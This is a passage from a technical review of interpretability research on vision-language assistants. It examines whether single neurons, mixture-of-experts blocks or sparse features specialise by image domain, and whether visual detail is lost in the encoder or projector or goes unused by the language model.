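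They used attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to a particular answer. The method needs pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Each neuron gets a score:

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × gradient

The z terms are the neuron's activations on the two inputs. The gradient measures how much a small change in that activation changes the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the detail and the answer depends on its response. A neuron that fires equally for 15 and 16 scores zero, even if it is highly selective for arithmetic.

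Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative input, and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on tasks in the same area and 2.5 points on tasks in different areas. The contrast was largest for language (20.4 points against less than 0.5) and smaller for social reasoning (7.9 against 2.0). Zeroing the neurons gave similar results, so the method of removal doesn't explain the effect.

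These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that separable neurons form only where the tokens differ. Physical and social reasoning tasks both use ordinary English, yet they depend on largely different neurons. Han and colleagues tested whether shared vocabulary within each area could explain the pattern, and found that the overlap between neurons contained information beyond the similarity of the prompts. Armstrong and colleagues may have missed such neurons because they chose neurons by average activity, or because their models were much smaller.

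The reply supports neuron-level specialisation, but not the inference from the 2024 experiment. Han and colleagues identified important neurons by their effect on the answer, whereas Huo and colleagues looked for neurons selective for a domain and assumed that these affected the answer. If the neurons that carry domain information to the answer are not the ones with the lowest entropy scores, switching off the low-entropy neurons doesn't show whether the model under-uses that information.

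All of Han and colleagues' models handle only text, and nobody appears to have applied the method to the five image domains. Aerial photographs would be practical to start with, because a researcher can edit a road out of a picture and ask the same question about both versions. Attribution patching would then rank the neurons by their effect on the answer about the road. Comparing the top of that ranking with the 2,120 remote-sensing neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's language model would directly measure the overlap between neurons that prefer aerial photographs and neurons the answer depends on.

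## The view that specialisation lies in expert blocks rather than single neurons

Tests on single neurons have given mixed results, possibly because a neuron is too small a unit. If a model spreads its knowledge of X-rays over hundreds of neurons, the group could be specialised even though no single neuron may stand out. Many recent vision-language assistants have such groups built in, called experts. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, examined the experts in three assistants on medical, mathematical and remote-sensing images. They concluded that the experts specialise by domain and that developers can use this when they train a model further.

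### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In Vicuna, the language model used in the 2024 assistants, each layer has one feed-forward network with 11,008 neurons, and every token passes through all of it. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the main model in the study, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

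The router is a matrix W with one row per expert. Multiplying a token's vector h by W gives each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layer keeps the K largest probabilities, rescales them to add up to one, and uses them to weight the outputs of the selected experts:

p = softmax(Wh)

α_i = p_i / (sum of the K largest probabilities)

output = Σ α_i E_i(h), summed over the K selected experts

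If the eight largest probabilities add up to 0.5 and one of those experts has a probability of 0.1, its output gets a weight of 0.2. The other 120 experts contribute nothing for that token. Even a selected expert may have little influence, because it can return a vector close to zero, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back*. So counting how often the router selects an expert has the same weakness as counting open gates in Vicuna.

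Developers adopted this design to save computation, not to sort knowledge by subject. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a term to the training objective that encourages even use. Qwen3-VL sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, so if its router used all experts equally in every domain, each expert would receive 6.25 per cent of the tokens from each domain.

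### Image tokens group by source, text tokens by grammar

Marsili and colleagues first compared images with text by recording which experts the router selected for 3,840 image patches and as many text tokens. In Qwen3-VL, 462 experts received at most 5 per cent of their tokens from text, while another cluster of 433 received 60 to 65 per cent. Gemma 4 26B-A4B showed a similar split, but Kimi-VL-A3B, which has only 64 experts per layer, did not.

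The researchers tested for domains by comparing the vectors that determine the routing. For each image patch, they found the k patches with the most similar vectors and calculated the share with the same label, a measure called nearest-neighbour purity. If eight of a patch's ten nearest neighbours come from its own dataset, its purity for the label "dataset" is 0.8. Of the three labels they tried for image patches (dataset, average colour and position in the picture), dataset gave the highest purity in both Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. Text tokens grouped by part of speech more than by dataset, so a noun from a medical question tends to lie closer to nouns from other subjects than to the verbs around it.

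Repeating the test with three domains, each represented by two datasets, gave the same order, although part of speech was only narrowly ahead for text. The repeat is weaker evidence for domains than it appears, because a patch whose neighbours all came from its own dataset would have perfect domain purity even if the model treated the domain's two datasets as unrelated.

In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, the satellite images and aerial photographs from RS-VQA landed close together, as did breast-tissue slides and MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. Huo and colleagues used only the aerial photographs, so the plot is some evidence that a remote-sensing preference can extend to satellite pictures. But the satellite and aerial images come from the same benchmark, and two-dimensional plots of this kind distort distances.

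Grouped vectors also don't show that the experts hold domain knowledge. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of a model's vectors, which need not match human categories. Marsili and colleagues therefore looked at the experts themselves, using 200 classes of everyday object from a single dataset to rule out differences between datasets. Classes with related meanings shared more experts, even when they looked different, as jellyfish and sea slugs do. The correlation between distance in meaning and shared experts was −0.38 in Qwen3-VL and about −0.35 in the other two assistants. In Qwen3-VL, meaning therefore accounts for about a seventh of the variation in shared experts, and most of the variation has other causes.

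### Reading an expert's speciality from its weights

Marsili and colleagues also proposed a method, ExpertLens, that labels experts without running the model on any images. The router selects an expert when the expert's row in the router matrix, w, points in a similar direction to the token's vector. The row therefore lies in the same space as the token vectors, so the logit lens can give it word scores too, using the model's output matrix U:

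z = Uw

score for a domain = (number of the ten highest-scoring words in z that relate to the domain) / 10

Qwen3-VL itself labelled which words relate to which domain, and an expert counted as a specialist if at least nine of its ten words related to the same domain. For example, the highest-scoring words for expert 93 in layer 18 relate to remote sensing, and remote-sensing images recruit it most strongly. Expert 121 in the same layer shows the same pattern for medicine, and expert 76 shows it for mathematics.

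Of the 128 experts in layer 18, 23 specialise in medicine, 44 in mathematics and 34 in remote sensing. On six test datasets, each group was generally most active on its own domain, though the mathematical experts' preference was weaker on text. The same pattern appears in other layers, but under a lenient criterion that counts a layer as a match if at least one of a group's two most preferred datasets belongs to its domain. If each domain has two of the six datasets, a random ranking would pass 60 per cent of the time.

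The labels are noisy as well. Marsili and colleagues list fragments that the model wrongly assigned to a domain, such as "ness" to medicine and "wards" to remote sensing. They also told the model to count digits and mathematical symbols as mathematical, which probably helps explain why ExpertLens found 2,768 mathematical specialists, about 45 per cent of all the experts.

It found 1,103 medical and 1,290 remote-sensing specialists. The reported overlap implies that the two sets share about 280 experts, whereas random sets of the same sizes would share about 230. An expert can be in both sets only if at least eight of its ten words count as both medical and geographical. Words like "imaging" could qualify, but many of the shared experts are probably labelling errors. The mathematical and medical sets share only about five experts, so the method separates some domains much better than others.

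### What training the selected experts achieves

If the selected experts are specialists, training them should be a good way to add more knowledge of their domain. Marsili and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on mathematics, then medicine, then remote sensing, with 4,000 examples for each. In each stage they updated only that domain's selected experts and the shared router, attention weights and output layer. They kept the vision encoder and the other experts fixed, though those experts still processed tokens.

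The table gives per cent accuracy on each domain at the end of that domain's stage, averaged over three runs. LoRA is a common, efficient method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

| Parameters trained | Mathematics | Medical | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 63.8 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| Selected experts and shared parameters | 64.6 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
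| Random experts and shared parameters | 60.8 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| LoRA | 55.8 | 52.0 | 49.4 |

Training only the selected experts worked as well as training everything, changed 22 to 47 per cent of the parameters and took a quarter of the time on average.

The evidence for domain specialisation is weaker because it rests on the comparison with random experts. On remote sensing, the selected experts are only 0.6 points ahead. Marsili and colleagues report their method's remote-sensing score for this training order in several places, and the figures range from 51.9 to 52.8, a spread wider than that lead. The medical advantage is larger, at 1.7 points, and the results for Kimi-VL are clearer. After all three stages, Kimi-VL scored 51.4 per cent on medical questions and 51.0 on remote sensing with selected experts, against 46.5 and 48.4 with random experts.

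Another control complicates the result for mathematics. When Marsili and colleagues drew the random experts only from those that ExpertLens had not selected, the model did as well on mathematics as with the selected experts, but worse on medicine and remote sensing. The mathematical set is so large that this control had to use about four fifths of the remaining experts, which may be enough to learn almost anything.

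Much of the gain also comes from training the shared parameters (the router, attention weights and output layer). Training the selected experts alone gave 49.4 per cent on medical questions and 48.7 on remote sensing. Training the shared parameters as well raised these scores by 4.7 and 4.1 points, to 54.1 and 52.8. These gains are several times the advantage of selected over random experts on those domains. No run trained the shared parameters alone, so the experts' own contribution is unknown.

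The best evidence for medical specialists comes from a different selection method. Marsili and colleagues ranked experts by how often the router selected them on the current domain, minus how often it selected them on the other domains. Training the top-ranked experts gave 55.5 per cent on medical questions at the end of the sequence, compared with 53.2 for ExpertLens and 52.7 for the experts the router selected most often on medical inputs. Subtracting selection on the other domains therefore added 2.8 points on medicine but only 0.5 on remote sensing, and it lowered the mathematics score by 0.8 points.

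The remote-sensing training set contains only RS-VQA questions. Since a network can learn to answer many of these from the wording alone, part of the improvement may have little to do with images. Marsili and colleagues did not test driving or document images, so their results cover only two of the five domains in the 2024 study.

They also did not switch any experts off in the main experiments or the appendix. The training results show which experts can usefully be trained further, but not whether the model currently needs those experts to answer a medical question. An expert could be easy to improve because the model had not been using it well.

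### Removing and boosting experts

Other researchers have intervened on experts directly, mostly in text models. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or health. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, accuracy fell by about 10 points when they kept a quarter of the experts and by 15 points when they kept an eighth. The experts a subject uses most are therefore not enough to handle that subject.

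They then trained a model in which all the tokens of a document had to use experts from the same limited pool. Because a document usually stays on one subject, the pools came to correspond to subjects without any labels. That model lost only 1 point when using a quarter of its experts and 3 points when using an eighth. Experts can therefore specialise by subject, but ordinary training doesn't make them specialise enough for each group to work alone.

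Load balancing may be one reason experts do not each specialise in a single subject. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that a small training batch contains few subjects, so the pressure to use experts evenly spreads the tokens of one subject over many experts. They also tested how mixed the experts are in two text models, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 in one cluster, and a random choice would spread them over about 17. The experts averaged about 11, so they are more coherent than chance, but each still covers many unrelated topics. An expert can therefore be polysemantic in the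 same way as a neuron.

Herbst and colleagues reach a more favourable view of experts as units. They compared 12 text models and found that single neurons inside experts detected concepts better than single neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks. They still rejected the idea that experts specialise in broad subjects. The experts they labelled performed narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

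The only intervention on experts here that involves images is by Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*. They identified experts that the router selects much more often on mathematical or scientific text than on general text, and raised those experts' router scores while the model answered questions about images:

r′ = r + λs

Here r is an expert's original score, s is the standard deviation of all the scores in the layer, and λ sets the strength of the boost. Over six benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points in Kimi-VL, 1.5 in Qwen3-VL and 1.2 in Llama 4 Scout. Boosting random experts lowered it by 0.8, 3.0 and 0.8 points respectively. These results are causal evidence that particular experts help with particular questions, and they include the random control that the 2024 accuracy tests lacked.

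The specialisation Xu and colleagues found is narrow. On MathVerse, a set of problems with geometric figures and graphs, boosting experts identified from matching text raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 1.9 points. Boosting experts identified from primary-school arithmetic raised it by only 0.25 points and lowered Llama 4 Scout's by 1.0. These experts seem to specialise in a type of reasoning, not in mathematics in general or a type of picture. Xu and colleagues did not test medical or aerial images.

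They propose that images activate too few of the experts the model needs for reasoning. This resembles the under-use argument of Huo and colleagues, but it concerns the model's skills instead of information about the domain. Qwen3-VL solved 92.8 per cent of a set of mathematical problems given as text and 87.4 to 89.0 per cent of the same problems given as images. Most of the failures on the image versions were reasoning errors, and the router selected a different mix of experts for the images. The gains from boosting support this explanation, although they are small.

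### Specialised neurons inside mixed experts

A domain's neurons may also be scattered across experts that serve several domains. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied neurons inside the experts of six text models, using text on medicine, mathematics, code and other subjects. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, which combines its activation, the router's weight for its expert and the length of its output direction.

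They kept the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random sets would share about 6 per cent. Most neurons found for only one domain were in experts with more than their share of that domain's neurons, but those experts also held neurons for other domains, so an expert can receive more medical text than average without specialising in medicine.

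This result supports the view that specialisation lies in single neurons, provided that researchers choose them by their contribution. But the format of the questions matters nearly as much as the subject. When the format changed from multiple choice to free text within the same subject, the overlap fell to 35 per cent on average. Some of the domain preferences in the 2024 study could therefore be preferences for a format.

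Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, trained small image networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts and found one expert that seemed to specialise in deer. On a broader set of images covering 1,854 kinds of object, it responded instead to grainy texture, which the deer photographs shared. A "remote-sensing" expert could likewise be responding to the fine, regular texture of ground seen from above. ExpertLens offers some protection against mistaking texture for subject matter, because it identifies the words associated with an expert from the expert's weights, without using images.

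### Sparse features learned from everyday photographs

The features of a sparse autoencoder are another possible unit of specialisation, since each can combine many neurons. In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one on image-token vectors from the assistant Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using only the everyday photographs of VQAv2. They sorted the features into 64 groups by concept, such as people or clothing. For each question, their system picks the relevant groups and strengthens their features in the image patches where those features are strongest.

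This raised accuracy by 3.1 points on CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth and spatial relations. On OmniMedVQA-Mini, a set of medical questions, it lowered accuracy from 65.30 to 63.10 per cent. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on diagnosing disease and 5.5 on a mixed category of biological attributes, but by 0.4 on identifying anatomy. Yan and colleagues suggest that features learned from everyday photographs lack medical concepts.

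If they are right, medical images need their own features, which would support domain specialisation at this level. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The system also lowered another assistant's counting accuracy by 8.3 points on ordinary images, so it can do harm without a change of domain. Repeating the medical test with features learned from medical images would show whether the missing concepts caused the harm.

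The unmodified assistant scored 97.6 per cent on recognising the type of medical image, but 63.7 per cent on diagnosing disease. It therefore had little room to improve at recognising image types in this test, and a unit that only signals that an image is an X-ray would add little to a diagnosis.

### What medical training does to the neurons

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared eight text models from three families, including general models and versions trained further on medicine. They ran 100 million tokens of medical articles through each model and counted a neuron as active when its gate was above zero.

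The medical and general versions of a model family had about the same share of active neurons, contrary to what the researchers expected. Mostly the same neurons were active in both versions. They measured this overlap with an edit distance, which can understate differences because it lets the two lists of neurons shift against each other, even though each neuron's position is fixed.

Neurons can change even when the number that fire stays the same. Tanwar and colleagues measured how much of each matrix's change lay along its original main directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In two medical models, the matrices that determine a neuron's gate and value scored 0.20 to 0.28, while the matrix of output directions scored at least 0.97. Medical training thus added new directions mainly to what the neurons respond to.

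They also switched neurons off in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Zeroing the 1 per cent with the highest average activation lowered performance on medical benchmarks by 20 per cent of its original value, zeroing 5 per cent lowered it by 62.6 per cent, and zeroing all of them lowered it by 93 per cent. The loss at 1 per cent is far larger than any loss Huo and colleagues saw after switching off about 0.6 per cent of an assistant's neurons.

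Tanwar and colleagues conclude that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information. But they chose neurons that were highly active on medical text without checking whether those neurons are just as active on other text. They report no control using randomly chosen neurons and no test on other subjects. The most active neurons may well support grammar or following instructions, in which case removing them would damage the model's answers on any subject.

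## Whether domain information is lost before the language model or ignored inside it

Huo and colleagues concluded from their deactivation results that the language model under-uses domain information. This assumes that the information reaches the language model, which deactivation could not check. Accuracy would also stay level if the vision encoder had never captured a useful detail or the projector had discarded it. Later studies have looked for where details disappear, mostly by training probes at successive stages of a multimodal model.

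### Three places where a detail can disappear

Suppose a user asks whether an aerial photograph shows a road, and the assistant wrongly answers "no". The encoder may have missed the road, perhaps because it is narrower than a patch. The projector may have discarded information that the encoder captured. Or the language model may have received the information and not used it. A researcher can distinguish these cases by training a probe to recognise roads from the vectors at each stage.

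| Where the detail is lost | Probe on the encoder's output | Probe on the projector's output | Probe on the language model's image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | fails | fails | fails |
| Projector | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Language model | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds, at least in some layers |

The wrong answer is the same in all three cases, and only the last is under-use by the language model.

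Some studies compare only two stages. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) trains a probe on the encoder's output to recover the layout of a grid, then compares the result with the multimodal model's written answer. A gap between them would show that the loss occurs after the encoder, but not whether it occurs in the projector or the language model.

An assistant can also fail because it lacks a fact. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated these errors from others in four assistants, using questions such as which region an insect is native to. They first asked whether the picture showed a particular insect, once giving the right name and three times giving a wrong one. An assistant passed only if it answered all four questions correctly. If it passed but got the region wrong, they asked about the region again with the insect's name in the question. A correct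 answer meant that the assistant had the fact but could not reach it from the picture, and another wrong answer suggested that it lacked the fact. Medical questions are especially prone to errors from missing facts, because an assistant could detect a shadow on an X-ray without having learned which disease it indicates.

Vo and colleagues also removed every question that any of the four assistants could answer with a blank white image in place of the picture. The medical and remote-sensing benchmarks in the 2024 study did not have this filter.

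### Evidence that is encoded but unused

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues give the most direct estimate of the third failure in *Encoded but Unused*, which measures how many errors occur even though the assistant's vectors contain the evidence for the right answer. They asked for the colour, material or shape of one object at a time in 6,074 everyday photographs, with the possible answers listed in random order. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on the language model Mistral. LLaVA-NeXT answered 39.2 per cent of the questions wrongly.

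Their probe builds on the logit lens. If the object is a yellow car, the method takes the image tokens that cover the car and ranks the whole vocabulary for each token at every layer. It then calculates how many of the competing colour words rank below "yellow":

score = (competing words ranked below "yellow") / (all competing words)

The ten other colours have four spellings each, so if 32 of these 40 entries rank below the highest-ranked spelling of "yellow", the score is 0.8. The method averages the scores over the car's tokens to get one number per layer, and a small classifier combines these numbers into a yes-or-no decision. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car.

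The researchers measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best combination of the two probes reached 0.95 on LLaVA-NeXT and 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL. Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-NeXT's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's.

Because the probe can be mistaken, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. They added noise to the object, enough to weaken the evidence without changing the right answer, and ran the probe again. They assume that when the evidence is truly absent, the probe misses it at least as often as it does on the noisy images. This gives

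share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (miss rate on original images) / (miss rate on noisy images)

LLaVA-NeXT's miss rate on the original images is 15.6 per cent. The published bound of 77.5 per cent implies a miss rate of about 69 per cent on the noisy images, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775. The bound for Qwen2.5-VL is 61.0 per cent.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because nobody can observe whether the evidence is actually present. But the broad conclusion does not depend heavily on it. Unused evidence would account for less than half of LLaVA-NeXT's errors only if the probe reported absent evidence as present more than two thirds of the time. For Qwen2.5-VL, the threshold is 40 per cent, so that result is less secure.

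The labels are a more practical worry, because the researchers merged 61 colour labels into 11 to simplify the answers, and "off white" became grey. The benchmark therefore marks an assistant wrong if it calls an off-white wall "white". The probe was trained on the same labels and may have learned their conventions. If so, the assistant would sometimes look as if it had ignored evidence when it had only named the colour differently.

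An intervention gives some causal support. The researchers multiplied the weight of the object's image tokens by about 7.4 in every attention step. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12 per cent of those where it had not, but it also made 4.7 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong. The probe therefore identifies errors that are easier to repair. Even so, about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained uncorrected, and the method requires the object's location as input.

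These figures describe errors only. LLaVA-NeXT answered 39.2 per cent of questions wrongly and had unused evidence in 84.4 per cent of those cases, or about a third of all its answers. The probe reads vectors inside the language model, so its results don't show whether the encoder or the projector caused the remaining errors.

### What the projector changes

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the projector's effect separately in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. For each picture, they found the most similar pictures using the encoder's vectors, repeated the search using the projector's output, and calculated the share of neighbours that appeared in both lists. This overlap was around 50 per cent for LLaVA and Idefics2 and only about 10 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL.

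A projector can change an image's nearest neighbour without losing information. For example, three images might lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the second is nearest to the first. If the projector multiplies the first coordinate by 3, the second image moves to (3, 0) and the third becomes nearest to the first. Dividing that coordinate by 3 recovers the original positions exactly.

The reordering can improve retrieval. Li and colleagues searched for photographs of the same bird species and counted how often one appeared among the five nearest pictures. The rate fell from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent after LLaVA's projector and from 30.8 to 25.3 per cent after Idefics2's, but it rose from 11.7 to 26.4 per cent after Qwen2.5-VL's, which disrupted the neighbour lists most. They suspect the rate rose because Qwen2.5-VL's developers kept training the encoder together with the rest of the model,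 while LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen.

Li and colleagues' second measure tests how well a new network can rebuild the encoder's vectors from the projector's output. On a standard set of photographs, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's lower error fits its design, since its projector keeps all 576 vectors per image, while Idefics2's reduces them to 64 and Qwen2.5-VL's to 144. But the rebuilding network was a small three-layer network for LLaVA and a transformer for the other two. When Li and colleagues tried a transformer on LLaVA, its error on one dataset was 0.237, against 0.050 for the small network, although both had the same vectors. They acknowledge that the error may come from the rebuilding network and not from the projector.

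The comparison within each assistant avoids this problem. In LLaVA, accuracy was lower when error was higher in the patches that contained the answer, but it was not related to error in other patches. In Idefics2, accuracy was lower when error was higher in any patch, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. For image captions, the correlation between error and quality was about −0.08 to −0.10 in LLaVA and −0.21 to −0.23 in Idefics2, so projector loss accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in caption quality in LLaVA and 5 per cent in Idefics2.

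LLaVA-NeXT has the same kind of two-layer projector as LLaVA, so its projector probably discards little. InstructBLIP's Q-Former condenses the image, as Idefics2's projector does, so it is more likely to discard detail.

Training the projector for a specific domain seems to improve performance without letting more detail through. In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained assistants further on four datasets, motivated by fields such as dermatology and agriculture. When they updated only the projector, the assistants became better at the domain, but the projector's output did not become richer in the domain's visual attributes. They conclude that the language model represents these attributes, even when its own weights stay fixed.

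If the original projector had been discarding the attributes, training should have made it keep them, and its output should have become richer. The result fits better with a projector that learned to put the same information in a form the language model could use. That would mean the language model initially received the information but failed to use it, and that a change outside the language model can fix this. Later work is compatible with this reading. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that image vectors are already partly aligned with the language model's word vectors at its input, as Krojer and colleagues also found.

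### Language models that rebuild missing detail

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) found that the language model can repair deficient visual input, a possibility that the division into three failures leaves out. The study tested whether assistants built on CLIP could identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, in 567 photographs with 2,840 marked regions. The task depends on information from surrounding patches, because a patch of fur is hard to identify as an ear without the rest of the cat.

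They applied the logit lens to the patches in each region and scored the rank of the correct word:

score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

In a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about eighth place. The assistants averaged about 0.8 or more. Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the marked region and the rest of the picture, in the encoder, the language model or both:

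- Blocking it in the language model lowered the score only slightly, so the encoder's vectors already contained most of the information.
- Blocking it in both made the score collapse.
- Blocking it only in the encoder left the score much closer to normal than to the collapsed level, because the language model gathered the missing context itself.

The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 recovered completely when the block covered the encoder's last six layers. When the block covered the last 18 of the 24 layers, the model recovered no better than with every layer blocked. The encoder therefore builds something early on that the language model cannot replace. The smaller assistants recovered less.

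A probe on the encoder's output can thus miss a detail that becomes readable later. The result also suggests another explanation for the deactivation scores. When Huo and colleagues zeroed fewer than 500 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's encoder, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the language model rebuilt what those neurons had contributed. If so, the language model would be doing more with the image, not under-using it. The comparison is loose because Takishita and colleagues blocked attention instead of removing neurons, and they scored single words in intermediate layers, not answers.

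### Medical images

For medical images, the weak point appears to be the encoder. In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open medical assistants on classifying breast tumours on ultrasound, detecting COVID-19 on CT scans, and detecting pneumonia on children's chest X-rays. The assistants did worse than conventional image classifiers. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network as a probe at every layer of the encoder, projector and language model, before and after training each assistant on the task.

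They name four failure modes:

- The encoder produces generic features that lack diagnostic detail.
- The projector dilutes fine detail.
- The language model fails to interpret the image tokens, which come before the question and so can't take it into account.
- Training for fluent text doesn't teach a model to map its vectors onto a fixed set of diagnoses.

There is little evidence that the projector loses domain information. In the paper's measurements, the projector mostly preserved the probe's accuracy, with negligible changes in either direction, and the paper describes the projector's impact as secondary.

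Their summary scores can give the opposite impression. On ultrasound, the average "feature health score" falls from 104.8 in the encoder to 85.0 in the projector. The score multiplies the probe's accuracy at the end of a module by a bonus for improvement and a penalty for fluctuation:

score = P_end × (1 + ln(P_end / √(P_start × P_min))) × exp(−0.2 × total change / P_end)

If accuracy rises steadily from 60 to 85 per cent in the encoder, the score is about 108. A projector that keeps accuracy at exactly 85 per cent scores only 85, although it has lost nothing.

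The accuracy figures for two of the assistants are more informative. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each assistant after training on the task, of a probe on its encoder's output, and of the same encoder trained directly on the diagnostic labels.

| Assistant | Method | Ultrasound | CT | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShizhenGPT-7B-VL | Assistant's answers | 86.0 | 81.3 | 73.7 |
| | Probe on the encoder | 84.7 | 79.8 | 74.5 |
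| | Encoder trained on labels | 89.3 | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Assistant's answers | 89.3 | 83.7 | 70.0 |
| | Probe on the encoder | 86.0 | 81.3 | 69.9 |
| | Encoder trained on labels | 93.3 | 89.1 | 85.2 |

In five of the six comparisons, the assistant did at least as well as the probe, so its language model left no readable diagnostic information unused. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The ultrasound scores are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests 150 test images and a standard error of nearly three points.

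Training the encoder on the labels raised X-ray accuracy by 14 to 15 points over the probe. The X-rays therefore contain diagnostic information that this type of encoder can learn to extract but did not extract in the assistant. Including the encoder in the assistant's ordinary training did not help; average results changed by −0.4 and +0.3 points in the two assistants tested. Training on large medical collections beforehand also helped little, as three medical assistants derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat it by only 0.6 to 1.4 points after the same task training.

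This is the reverse of the result for colours and materials, and training may account for part of the difference. Each medical model was trained on the exact task before it was tested, while the models in *Encoded but Unused* and the 2024 study were not. A model without that training might leave much more diagnostic information unused. The medical result therefore sets an upper limit on what the encoder offers, but it does not show how close LLaVA-NeXT comes to that limit on PMC-VQA.

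Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, found a problem further along. With three clinicians, they built about 28,000 questions on medical images, each about a marked organ or lesion. They then measured how much attention the last token of the question paid to the marked area:

attention ratio = attention inside the box / average attention for a box of that size

A ratio of 1 means no preference for the marked area. A second measure was how evenly the attention covered that area. All eight medical assistants, including one whose encoder was trained on biomedical images, focused less accurately on medical images than on everyday photographs across most layers. So did LLaVA-1.5, a general assistant.

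A language model may attend poorly to an image because it fails to use the information it receives, or because the encoder didn't supply that information. If the encoder's vectors for a lesion resemble those for healthy tissue, the language model can't tell where to focus. Liu and colleagues did not probe the vectors, so their measurements don't show which explanation is right. They found that blocking attention to the regions the model seemed to focus on least improved results on six medical benchmarks without any training, so at least some usable information was reaching the language model.

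### Charts and text in pictures

Charts give the clearest example of a detail that the encoder captures but the full model fails to report. For *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues generated 768 simple scatter plots with up to 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and colour. They asked LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 to count the points, give their coordinates and do simple calculations with them. Counting accuracy fell from 100 per cent with one point to zero with 16 in all three models.

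Linear probes recovered the coordinates from every assistant's encoder with 100 per cent accuracy, even for positions left out of the probes' training. Inside the language models, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply and never recovered in LLaVA-OneVision, rose gradually but stayed below the encoder's level in LLaMA-3.2, and remained fairly high in InternVL3. InternVL3 also did best when the assistants listed the coordinates themselves. It was almost perfect even on crowded plots, while the other two fell to about 20 per cent.

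Supplying the correct coordinates improved most answers from LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, so their arithmetic was not the main problem. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the errors to the hand-off between vision and language. Their probes covered the layers of the encoder and of the language model, which leaves open whether the projector or the language model's first layers made the coordinates unreadable. The probes were also linear, so the information may have survived in a form they could not detect. Training on 100,000 examples raised accuracy from between 54 and 67 per cent to between 78 and 86 per cent, which is still short of perfect on very simple plots.

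For written text, a model's own transcription can serve as the probe. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) tested a Qwen model on questions about articles, given first as text and then as pictures of the text. When asked to transcribe the pictures, the model recovered 98.7 per cent of the words. For questions it got right from the text but wrong from the picture, it transcribed 196 of the 210 sentences containing the evidence almost completely (93.3 per cent). For questions it got right both ways, it did so for 94.8 per cent of such sentences, a difference well within chance.

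This is better evidence than a probe can give that the model under-uses the information, because the model produced the words, so the information must have passed through the whole system. But the evidence covers only clean printed text, and scanned letters from the 1960s would be harder to transcribe. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports the same gap and finds that models need fewer pixels to recognise text in an image than to use it. Letting the model reason in words before it answers closes the gap.

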